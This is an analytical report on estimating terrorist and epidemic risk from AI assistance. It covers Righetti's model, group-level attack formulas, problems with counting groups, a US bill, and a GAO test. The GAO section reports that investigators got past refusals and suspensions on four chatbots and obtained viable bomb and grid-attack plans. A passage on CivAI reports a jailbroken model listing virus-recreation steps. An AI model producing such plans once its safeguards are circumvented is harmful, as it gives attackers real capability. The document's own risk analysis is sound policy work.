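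The next number, the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory if nobody stopped them, depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that of those willing to work for one month, about a third would work for three months and only 8% for a year. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Together, these figures imply that people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of graduates' successes. AI would therefore change the total much only if it got novices to succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

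Someone who can make a virus in a laboratory may still fail outside one, because of suppliers' checks, an improvised workplace or the police. Righetti puts the chance of overcoming these obstacles at 65% for biologists and 26% for everyone else. This is higher than for an average novice, since anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. (The summary table in Righetti's report labels this row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

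The attempt rate is the hardest number to estimate. An attempt means at least a month of work on such a weapon in a given year. Righetti looked for events that might be about as rare. Known plots to assassinate a US president come to about 0.1 per million Americans per year, and cases in which a science graduate might plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon to about 0.01 per million. Survey answers for science graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100 per million, though Righetti thinks some respondents misread the question. The model uses 0.03 per million.

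| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.00585 | 0.00156 | 0.00026 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. For the biologists, for example:

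$$150{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.65 \times \frac{0.3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00585$$

The three columns add up to 0.00767 releases a year, or about one every 130 years. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, because the attacker may pick a virus that doesn't spread well. That makes the yearly probability of an epidemic about 0.15% (0.00767 × 0.2 = 0.0015). The biologists account for about three-quarters of that probability, although they are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the model.

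### The same model with AI

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI became a good coach for both the laboratory work and the planning. The scenario assumes a trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a flu virus within three months by ten percentage points. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no effect close to this size with models from mid-2025, and AI may or may not have reached this level of help since.

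| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 1.1%. Righetti's simulation, which draws many random values for each input, gives 1.05%. Science graduates now account for most of the risk.

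In the simulation, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises sevenfold. The simulation assumes that attempt rates double in two of the three categories. Without that assumption, the risk would rise only by a factor of about four and a half. Most of the people whom AI makes capable belong to groups that very rarely want to start an epidemic, so counting capable people exaggerates how much the risk has grown.

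Ability and willingness matter much more in combination than alone. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. With only their attempt rate raised, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. With both raised, they exceeded 100,000 a year.

The scenario assumes that everyone can get the AI's help. A rough correction for safeguards is easy, because the risk adds up person by person. If a share $f$ of would-be attackers has effective access, the yearly probability is about

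$$0.15\% + f \times 0.9\%$$

or a little under 0.4% if a quarter of them do. The relevant share is that of would-be attackers, who may work much harder than ordinary users to get past a refusal.

### How much the figures can bear

Righetti's 90% interval is 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The overlap doesn't imply that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty is about how many people want to start an epidemic and whether a release would spread, which affects both estimates in the same direction. The ratio between the estimates is therefore probably better known than either estimate.

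The central figures are medians, which can mislead when the uncertainty is this lopsided. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (one with a long upper tail, which Righetti assumes for many of the inputs), the mean probability is about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it. The mean is the better figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it accounts for the possibility that the risk is far higher than the median.

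The same issue affects the estimated deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000 without AI and 14,000 with it. The figures probably differ because 2.5 million is close to the mean of a very skewed range, while the reported totals are medians.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. The specialists alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%, so they expected AI to triple the risk, not multiply it by seven. They also thought AI would make far fewer people capable, about 350,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, some of them gave ranges that didn't overlap.

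The fact that no epidemic of this kind has happened barely tests the model. Even if the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without one. Attempts are a better check because the model implies many more of them. If the attempt rates apply to everyone in the three categories, they imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide without AI. The University of Maryland's database has about two events a year involving pathogens, including those involving organised groups and plots that never went beyond talk.

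Either most attempts never become public or the assumed rates are too high, and both are plausible. Righetti notes that the United States has had about eight public ricin cases this century, while some specialists believe that more than ten people there intend to use ricin each year. The discrepancy matters less than it seems, because about two of the 2.6 attempts are by people with neither a science degree nor a biology doctorate, who account for only about 3% of the risk without AI.

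### A version for groups

Terrorist organisations are too few and too different from one another for population averages to work well. It is better to give each group its own attempt rate and success probability and add up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_i a_i \times p_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the number of attempts group $i$ makes per year, $p_i$ is the chance that one of them succeeds, and $\lambda$ is the expected number of successful attacks per year. If attacks happen independently of one another, the probability of at least one in a year is

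$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

$P$ is almost equal to $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small, but close to 100% when $\lambda$ is large. A world with 100 successful bombings a year and one with 200 are both certain to have at least one, so $P$ can't distinguish them. For common attacks, it makes more sense to report $\lambda$.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 terrorist groups and three of them try to make a biological weapon. Each of the three makes 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. An attempt has a 1% chance of success without AI and 3% with it. Without AI, $\lambda$ is 0.0015 (3 × 0.05 × 0.01). If the three groups get access to AI, it rises to 0.0045.

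Access for the other 97 groups adds nothing as long as they don't attempt an attack. But if access led each of them to make 0.001 attempts a year, or one every 1,000 years, together they would add about 0.003 (97 × 0.001 × 0.03), as much as access for the three committed groups.

| Groups with access | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 1.5% |
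| The three that already try | 0.0045 | 4.4% |
| The other 97, and none of them starts trying | 0.0015 | 1.5% |
| The other 97, and each makes 0.001 attempts a year | 0.0044 | 4.3% |
| All 100, and the 97 make 0.001 attempts each | 0.0074 | 7.1% |

An attempt rate of 0.001 per group is too low to measure. Ten years of perfect surveillance of all 97 groups would probably turn up one attempt or none. An analyst who knew exactly how many groups had access might still be unable to tell whether the risk had tripled or stayed the same.

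The formula also assumes that one attack doesn't lead to others. Righetti warns that terrorism comes in waves and that media coverage may inspire imitators. If each successful attack, including those by imitators, directly inspired half an attack on average, the expected number would double. The chance of at least one attack would stay the same, because imitators can only act after a first attack.

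### When a larger count means more risk

As in the expected-harm formula, the effect of access is the number of groups that have it times $\bar{\Delta}$, the average increase per group in successful attacks per year. A larger count means a proportionally larger risk only if the new groups resemble the old ones. In the example, $\bar{\Delta}$ is 0.001 when only the three committed groups have access. When all 100 have it and the other 97 aren't interested, $\bar{\Delta}$ falls to 0.00003, so the risk is the same even though the count is 33 times larger.

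Conventional attacks are much closer to the simple case, because most groups already carry them out. Suppose each of the 100 groups attempts ten bombings a year and AI raises their success rate from 50% to 55%. Each group that gains access then adds half a successful bombing a year, and ten more groups add five. Large groups attack far more often than small ones, so weighting each group by its past attacks would be more accurate. But even an unweighted count would usually show correctly whether the risk is rising or falling.

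For biological weapons, a count of all groups with access could easily be misleading about the risk of attack. If 50 of the 100 groups gained access at random, there would be a 12% chance that they included all three of the committed groups and the same chance that they included none. In practice, access isn't random. A group that wants a biological weapon has more reason than others to look for a model that will help, and the alliances that spread AI skills are also associated with interest in such weapons. The first few groups to get effective access for this purpose may therefore account for most of the risk, and later increases in the count may add little to it.

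It would be more useful to count only the groups that have seriously considered a biological weapon and have effective access to a model that can help with one. In the example, this count can only range from zero to three, and each additional group adds 0.001 attacks a year. The rough estimate that 9 to 27 groups on the US list make organised use of AI helps little in judging biological risk, because it includes groups whether or not they want such a weapon.

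### Where the numbers could come from

Calculating the real probability of an attack would require attempt rates and success probabilities for actual groups, and few of these have ever been measurable. One way to estimate them is to use expert panels, as Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI do. They treat the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could both attract new attackers and speed up existing ones. They also break an attack into steps, which the experts judge one by one.

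The most useful part of the method is its link to test results. For each step, the experts estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed using a model that could solve a given test problem but nothing harder. They repeat this for about five problems of increasing difficulty, rather than judging one particular AI model. When a new model comes out, analysts can then read an estimate off its test score without assembling another panel. A panel can need up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, by which time the model may be out of date.

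In a small check of whether their reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that reviewers can catch bad numbers in cybercrime, where they can compare them with many past attacks. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for biological weapons, where a false figure might seem as plausible as a true one.

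They also tried replacing the experts with AI models playing specialists. The simulated experts gave similar answers whichever of two comparable hacking tests they worked from. But for AI that had mastered one of those tests, their estimates of its usefulness to attackers were much lower than the human experts'. So consistent answers from simulated experts aren't necessarily right.

Murray and colleagues don't model how the chance of success affects the number of people who try, although they say one would expect more attempts when success is more likely. This gap is important for counting groups because, in the 100-group example, the 97 uncommitted groups add risk only if a higher chance of success leads some of them to try. With epidemics, a few attacks would cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages and probably understate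 this kind of risk.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, applied the method to biological weapons but left the yearly number of attacks and the deaths per attack blank. In cybercrime, analysts can correct a wrong estimate when new incident data come in. There are effectively no past cases of sophisticated biological attacks, so experts can refine their estimates but have no data to confirm them.

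The paper does improve on the usual way of calculating an attacker's chance of success, which is to multiply the chances of getting through each stage. That method is correct only if there is one way through. If an attacker has two independent ways past an obstacle and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A model that includes only one of them underestimates his chance of getting past the obstacle by about half. A reassuringly low estimate may therefore partly reflect routes the analyst left out.

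The paper proposes that a safety threshold apply once experts judge, with high confidence, that AI has raised the chance of a successful attack by an agreed factor, such as two, and that the gain comes at the stages that currently stop attackers. Better answers to questions that models already answer well wouldn't count. Nobody can apply this rule yet, because no existing test combines coverage of the whole process, room for higher scores and broad acceptance among researchers.

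Leaving the numbers blank avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model. A company that releases it is acting as if the added risk were acceptable, whether or not it has written down an estimate. Righetti's figures are more useful for that decision than no figures, as long as people quote the ranges with them, because critics can at least say which number is wrong.

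Kempkey and colleagues take a middle course by judging whether AI-assisted planning will increase terrorist attacks, but not by how much. They see a "realistic possibility" that it will raise the number of attempts and their success rate in the near term, and think this is likely once AI agents improve. On the British intelligence scale they use, a "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40% to 50%, in this case of any increase, however small.

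Kempkey and colleagues also give a reason to expect that groups with the same AI will differ in their probability of success. People who fight in wars learn things that a chatbot can't teach, such as how to use a weapon under pressure and avoid countermeasures. Kempkey and colleagues think this learning is likely to raise success rates but unlikely to raise the number of attempts, because it adds skill and not motive. Their main example is drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. So far, they have seen human skill spread this way, but not advanced AI capabilities. But if an experienced group and an isolated one both gain access to a model, the experienced one can probably do more with the model's advice.

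Adding up the risks from the separate routes to an attack would be a mistake. The spread of AI contributes to several routes, so a sum would count it more than once. The routes could also reinforce one another, which would make the sum too low. Kempkey and colleagues point out both problems but don't try to say which is larger.

### Attackers who change their plans

All these calculations assign fixed probabilities to attackers' actions, as if terrorism were like equipment failure. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this is "unjustified in general". Unlike equipment, terrorists look for information and compare ways of attacking before deciding, so the probability of each attack depends on what defenders do and what the attackers find out.

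Suppose a group can attack in two ways, one that works 30% of the time and one that works 20% of the time. It uses the better one. The government then improves its defences and cuts that method's success rate to 5%. The group switches to the other method and still succeeds 20% of the time. An analyst who treated the group's choice of method as fixed would have predicted 5%. Similarly, closing a group's accounts with one AI company can reduce the risk of attack by less than expected if the group moves to another company or to an open-weight model.

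Attackers may also know things that analysts don't. Suppose an attack would succeed 5% of the time at a well-guarded site and 45% of the time at a poorly guarded one. An analyst who doesn't know which site is better guarded might reasonably use the average, 25%. A group that has watched both sites will choose the weak one and succeed 45% of the time. In a later exchange, Brown and Cox wrote that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge "may be worse than useless" in such cases. AI that helps a group research its targets could make the analyst's error larger, even if it didn't improve the group's weapons.

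The objection is particularly serious for attempt rates. Suppose a group values a successful biological attack as much as 20 successful bombings, and its bombings work half the time. At a 1% chance of success, attempting a biological attack is worth 0.2 successful bombings to the group, compared with 0.5 for attempting a bombing, so it chooses bombs. If uplift raises the chance to 2%, the biological attempt is worth 0.4 and the group still chooses bombs. At 3% it is worth 0.6, and the group switches. A risk model with a fixed attempt rate of zero would miss this switch, because it would put the probability of a successful biological attack at zero whatever the chance of success per attempt.

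Barry Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations that he and his co-authors had already identified in their work on probabilistic methods for terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that he hadn't refuted any of their technical points. They seem to have the stronger argument on the substance, because knowing about a limitation is a reason to be careful with the results but doesn't make them more accurate.

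A stronger reply is to model the attacker's choice. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists several papers that take up this idea, including one on game theory and one by Parnell, Smith and Moxley that models bioterrorism with an "intelligent adversary". In a simple game, the defender acts first, and the attacker sees the result and picks the best remaining option. The analyst then has to know what the attacker wants and believes, instead of guessing how likely each attack is.

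That information is often missing, and terrorists do not always choose well. A model of a perfectly rational attacker would have predicted a more patient programme than Aum Shinrikyo's. Their behaviour probably lies between a fixed habit and an ideal choice, so it makes sense to calculate both cases and treat the results as rough limits.

The objection is most damaging when a government uses fixed probabilities to decide which targets to protect, since attackers can switch to unprotected ones. It matters less for estimating whether AI has made the yearly risk of an epidemic closer to one in 1,000 or one in 100. Righetti's doubled attempt rates also account for adaptation in a simple way. The doubling is a guess, but readers can replace it with their own figure and see how the result changes.

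In the 100-group example, the result is sensitive to this guess. If all 100 groups have access and none changes its behaviour, $\lambda$ is 0.0045. If ten of the 97 uncommitted groups decided that a biological weapon had become worth pursuing and tried as often as the original three, they would add 0.015 (10 × 0.05 × 0.03). This would raise $\lambda$ to 0.0195, or about a 2% chance of an attack each year. That is more than four times the risk with fixed attempt rates, although the number of groups with access is the same.

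## Who could collect the number and how it could mislead

AI developers, governments and researchers each hold part of the evidence needed to count the terrorist groups with access to AI. Developers have users' conversations, payment details and records of banned accounts, but often don't know who the users are. Police and intelligence agencies know more about who belongs to which group. They can also search seized phones and laptops and question informants, which are almost the only ways to find out that a group runs a model offline. Researchers have interviews, court records and archives of propaganda. They publish more than companies or agencies do, but have fewer ways to check what they hear.

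Suppose a developer finds ten linked accounts asking about captured weapons. An intelligence agency has a seized laptop with a login for one of them, and a researcher has interviewed a defector who remembers the man who set them up. By combining their evidence, they could show that one named group makes organised use of AI. If they don't share it, the developer won't know who ran the accounts, the agency will know only that one fighter used a chatbot, and the researcher won't be able to corroborate the defector's story.

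### What keeps the records apart

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle. Nearly all of a chatbot's users have nothing to do with terrorism, so a company needs a good reason to read someone's conversations and a stronger one to call the police. OpenAI's staff considered calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect but didn't. A lower threshold might have led to a warning in that case, but it would also lead companies to report many harmless users, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

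Agencies keep their findings secret because a published detail about a group's use of AI could expose the informant who supplied it. Researchers have to protect their interviewees for the same reason. A developer that announces that terrorists used its model also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Victims' families are already suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. The risk of such lawsuits gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly for terrorists among their users.

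Even if everyone shared their records, someone would still have to match them to terrorist groups, and a case like the unnamed Yemen cell reported by Anthropic might match several groups or none. Developers also can't supply records of how people use models offline. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre backed by the US Department of Homeland Security, has found extremists increasingly turning to "uncensored" models. If so, developers' records will cover a shrinking share of use. Tech Against Terrorism found only one sign of extremists using any of the models it tested in October, so it is unclear how far this shift has gone.

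A neutral body could match the reports without reading any conversations if it had each group's name, the dates, the kind of model, the level of access and the type of evidence. Totals alone wouldn't be enough. If a company reports 12 groups and an agency reports 20, the combined number could be anywhere from 20 to 32, and capture-recapture requires knowing how many groups both found. Sharing only these details would protect most users' privacy, but it wouldn't help with unnamed users or offline models.

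### A bill to require yearly assessments

In November 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), which would create something close to a regular official record. The version sent to the full House a week earlier would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess the terrorist threat from generative AI within a year of the Act becoming law, and then annually for five years. Each assessment would have to analyse the previous year's incidents in which a foreign terrorist organisation or an individual used AI, or tried to, either to spread extremist messages and recruit people to violence or to improve the ability to develop or deploy CBRN weapons.

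The department would have to publish the unclassified part of each assessment. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to share what they know with the department, which would also review information from fusion centres, the local offices where police and federal agencies exchange information about threats. The bill requires nothing of AI companies, so the assessments would include their records only if the companies volunteered them or an agency had already obtained them.

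The bill doesn't require the department to analyse conventional attacks, such as ISWAP's raids or the Delhi car bomb, though the department could choose to. Yet the evidence that terrorists use AI is strongest for bombings and raids. The House text also calls for information on incidents, with no list or total of the terrorist organisations that use AI. Senator Rick Scott's office nevertheless announced the Senate version as legislation "to Track Terrorist Organizations Who Use Artificial Intelligence". The House text does cover individuals, whom a count of groups would miss.

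The bill hasn't become law. The Senate referred it to its Homeland Security committee on 20 November 2025, and LegiScan (2025), a website that tracks legislation, lists no action since. Scott and Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced their companion bill, also called the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), on 11 June 2026, and it went to the same committee. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The committee may be more interested then, because Maggie Hassan, who takes over as its chair in the new year, plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

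### Three questions and a different report

August Pfluger, who sponsored the House bill, also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. In a letter of 17 March, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), he asked what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorist activities, how their use of AI has changed the work of federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies to detect and limit that use. Good answers to the last two questions would show who holds the evidence for a count and how much of it they already share. GAO told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that it had accepted the request but was waiting for staff to finish other work.

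GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, leaves all three of Pfluger's questions open. Hassan requested the report, and GAO began work on it in December 2025, three months before Pfluger wrote. Its stated aim was to describe how people could misuse commercial AI, which did not include what agencies know about terrorists' use of it. GAO's investigators showed what they themselves could get from chatbots, but that doesn't establish how terrorists' abilities have changed.

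The investigators chose the four most-used AI platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. Two platforms produced plans for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans to attack the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these measures with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours.

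GAO checked the plans with experts, including the commander of a bomb squad, and visited sites. It judged the plans viable despite some mistakes. In one case the roads were in the wrong places, and in another high walls would have made the targets hard to see, Mascaro reports. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved is an estimate, because none of the four tests was done without AI for comparison. GAO also ran only one test per platform, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes, so the results can't rank the platforms or show how often each would fail.

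All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester who lies about his purpose can get harmful content, but it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and objected to the comparison between models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

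One company, which GAO didn't name, discussed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with them. The company judged that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

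The exchange also shows the uses and limits of developers' records for a count. A company can analyse a user's behaviour in detail once it knows which prompts to look at, but GAO ran its tests without the companies' knowledge. Until it came forward, its accounts would have looked much like those of people planning a real attack. A developer that counted suspicious accounts would have included GAO's, along with those of any journalists and academics running similar tests.

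Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but a government that wanted a count of groups would have to collect different data.

### How the count can move without the risk

Public records of incidents can grow for reasons unrelated to terrorists. In April 2026 NCITE's researchers showed members of Congress what models without safeguards could produce. The OECD's international incident database then listed the demonstration as *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026). The automated explanation for including it was that the models had actually generated harmful material. The entry is defensible in a database of AI hazards, but anyone who used the database to track terrorist use of AI would wrongly include this briefing in the count.

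Changes in detection are a bigger problem. The invented figures below show how the number of groups observed using AI can diverge from the number that use it.

| Situation | Groups using AI | Share discovered | Groups observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Researchers gain access to more former members | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Use doubles while agencies lose investigators | 40 | 10% | 4 |
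| Bans push half the groups to offline models that nobody detects | 20 | 10% | 2 |

Better detection makes the threat appear to double in the second row, and bans make it appear to halve in the last. In the third row, twice as many groups use AI, but the count stays the same.

Something like the case in the second row has already happened. In July 2026, Juelich's study added three groups to the public record of organised use, although the training it described had begun around 2023. The case in the third row is also realistic. The Justice Department and the FBI have lost more than 15,000 staff, according to a report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that is fiercely critical of the Trump administration. Few of them can have worked on terrorists' use of chatbots, but an agency with fewer investigators will probably seize and search fewer phones.

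Analysts could correct for some of this by dating each case to when the group used AI, not when the public found out, and revising earlier years as new evidence arrives. They could also publish how much they searched. If police find signs of AI use on 10 of 100 seized devices one year and on 30 of 300 the next, the number of cases has tripled but the share is still 10%. The shares are comparable only if police seize similar devices from similar people each year.

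A count should also come out the same when someone else repeats it. Without written rules, analysts would probably disagree about the Yemen case. One might record a failed attempt because ABC News describes users who "unsuccessfully attempted" to build missiles with Anthropic's model. Another might record effective access after reading that the cell came away with a working simulation toolkit. If two people classified every case independently, they could at least see how often they disagreed.

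People could also manipulate the number, especially if it became a performance target. A developer could report fewer groups by recording more users as unidentified, and an agency that wanted a larger budget could count supporters as members. A government could reduce the total by taking groups off its list. Terrorist groups might exaggerate their use of AI to impress recruits, or hide it to protect their accounts.

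A count of groups also stops rising once it includes every group. The count for nominal access is almost at that point. The count for organised use can rise further, but once it includes most of the 70 or so groups on the US list, it will hardly change as models improve. A group that moves from a chatbot that can translate a manual to one that can supervise laboratory work would still count as one group, unless the count specifies a level of capability.

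### Other things to count

The best indicator depends on the kind of attack. A government worried about bombings needs to know about groups that already carry them out, while one worried about epidemics also needs to know about individuals who belong to no group.

| Indicator | Risk it follows best | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with organised use of AI | Conventional attacks by established groups | It rises when researchers look harder |
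| Groups with effective access and an interest in biological weapons | Biological attacks by organisations | One wrong judgement about a group's intentions can change it greatly |
| Attempts detected | Common attacks, including those by lone actors | It rises with better policing and misses plots that nobody notices |
| People able to make a pathogen | Biological attacks, if the share who want to attack stays the same | Nearly everyone it includes is harmless |

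Detected attempts have an advantage over the other indicators because an attempt is evidence of both intention and action. Enough attempts at bombings and shootings are detected to show a large change within a few years, but detected attempts to cause an epidemic are far too rare for this.

The number of groups with both access and biological intent comes closest to the group-level formula, but the evidence about intentions is mostly secret, so the public would have to trust an agency's figure. The number may also be too small to publish safely. If a government announced that it had risen from two to three, a group that had just begun to look for a pathogen might guess that it had been detected.

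### CivAI's estimate of capable people

Of these indicators, only the number of people able to make a pathogen has published figures showing rapid growth. CivAI, an American non-profit that demonstrates AI's dangers, estimated in August 2025 that AI had raised the number of people who could recreate a virus like polio from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000. It projected 1.5 million for 2028. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) reports these figures without a method or a range, so it is hard to tell how much of the estimate comes from data.

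The figures imply that the number grew by about 88% a year from 2022 to 2025 and will grow by about 96% a year until 2028, so the projection may be little more than a continuation of the earlier trend. CivAI's co-founder, Lucas Hansen, also showed Gross how a jailbroken Claude model could, within seconds, list the steps for recreating the virus. This demonstrates access to instructions, but Hansen said that recreating the virus would still require laboratory equipment, rare materials and many difficult steps.

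The trial by Hong and colleagues, held the same summer, gives little support for such a large increase among novices. Even the top of its confidence interval was a 2.6-fold improvement, while CivAI's total rises nearly sevenfold. People with some training might account for the difference, but their laboratory gains are still unknown.

In Righetti's model, 89,000 people could carry out such an attack without AI, about three times CivAI's figure for 2022. Righetti's number should be smaller than CivAI's, because it counts only people who could also afford the work and get past the obstacles outside a laboratory. Since the two estimates differ this much even without AI, CivAI's increase from 30,000 to 200,000 shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

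Even if CivAI is right, the added risk depends on who the additional 170,000 people are. Righetti assumes that science graduates without AI make 0.03 attack attempts per million people a year. At that rate, the additional people would add about one attempt every 200 years. At the rate Righetti assumes for biologists with doctorates, they would add one every 20 years. CivAI's estimate doesn't show which rate applies.

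### Which policies the numbers could guide

A count of groups with organised use would be most helpful for deciding whether to require identity checks on AI accounts. If 15 of 20 known groups used company-run chatbots and five used offline models, checks could affect at most 15. If only five used company-run chatbots and 15 used offline models, the checks would mostly inconvenience ordinary customers. Analysts would also need to record who opened the accounts. Foreign trainers helped set up ISWAP's accounts, so a check might have examined a trainer with convincing documents and not the commander who asked the questions. In that case, finding the trainers would be more useful.

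Managed access applies a similar idea to specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that help scientists design proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposes that developers sort these tools by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users of the more dangerous ones have a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is similar. Such checks would keep out most terrorist groups, so the number of groups with chatbots is a poor guide to the risk from these tools. Developers need to know how much a tool would help a capable insider before they release it.

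DNA order screening depends even less on the count, because a company that screens orders checks every customer, whether they belong to a known group, act alone or work at a university. According to Gross, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses federal research funding to encourage customer checks and proposes that companies share data to find malicious customers. Sharing matters because a customer refused by one company can try another.

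The case for screening rests mainly on how bad an epidemic could be. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran describe an exercise that NTI held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, in which one fictional extremist group used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. If screening reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by one in a million, it would prevent 60 expected deaths a year. That figure is the same whether nine groups or 27 make organised use of AI.

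Screening would produce better evidence about attempts, because companies could record which orders they refused and why. Most refusals would probably involve careless paperwork or legitimate research, so investigators would have to follow up each one before counting it as an attempt. The number would also jump in the first year of compulsory screening, simply because more companies were checking.
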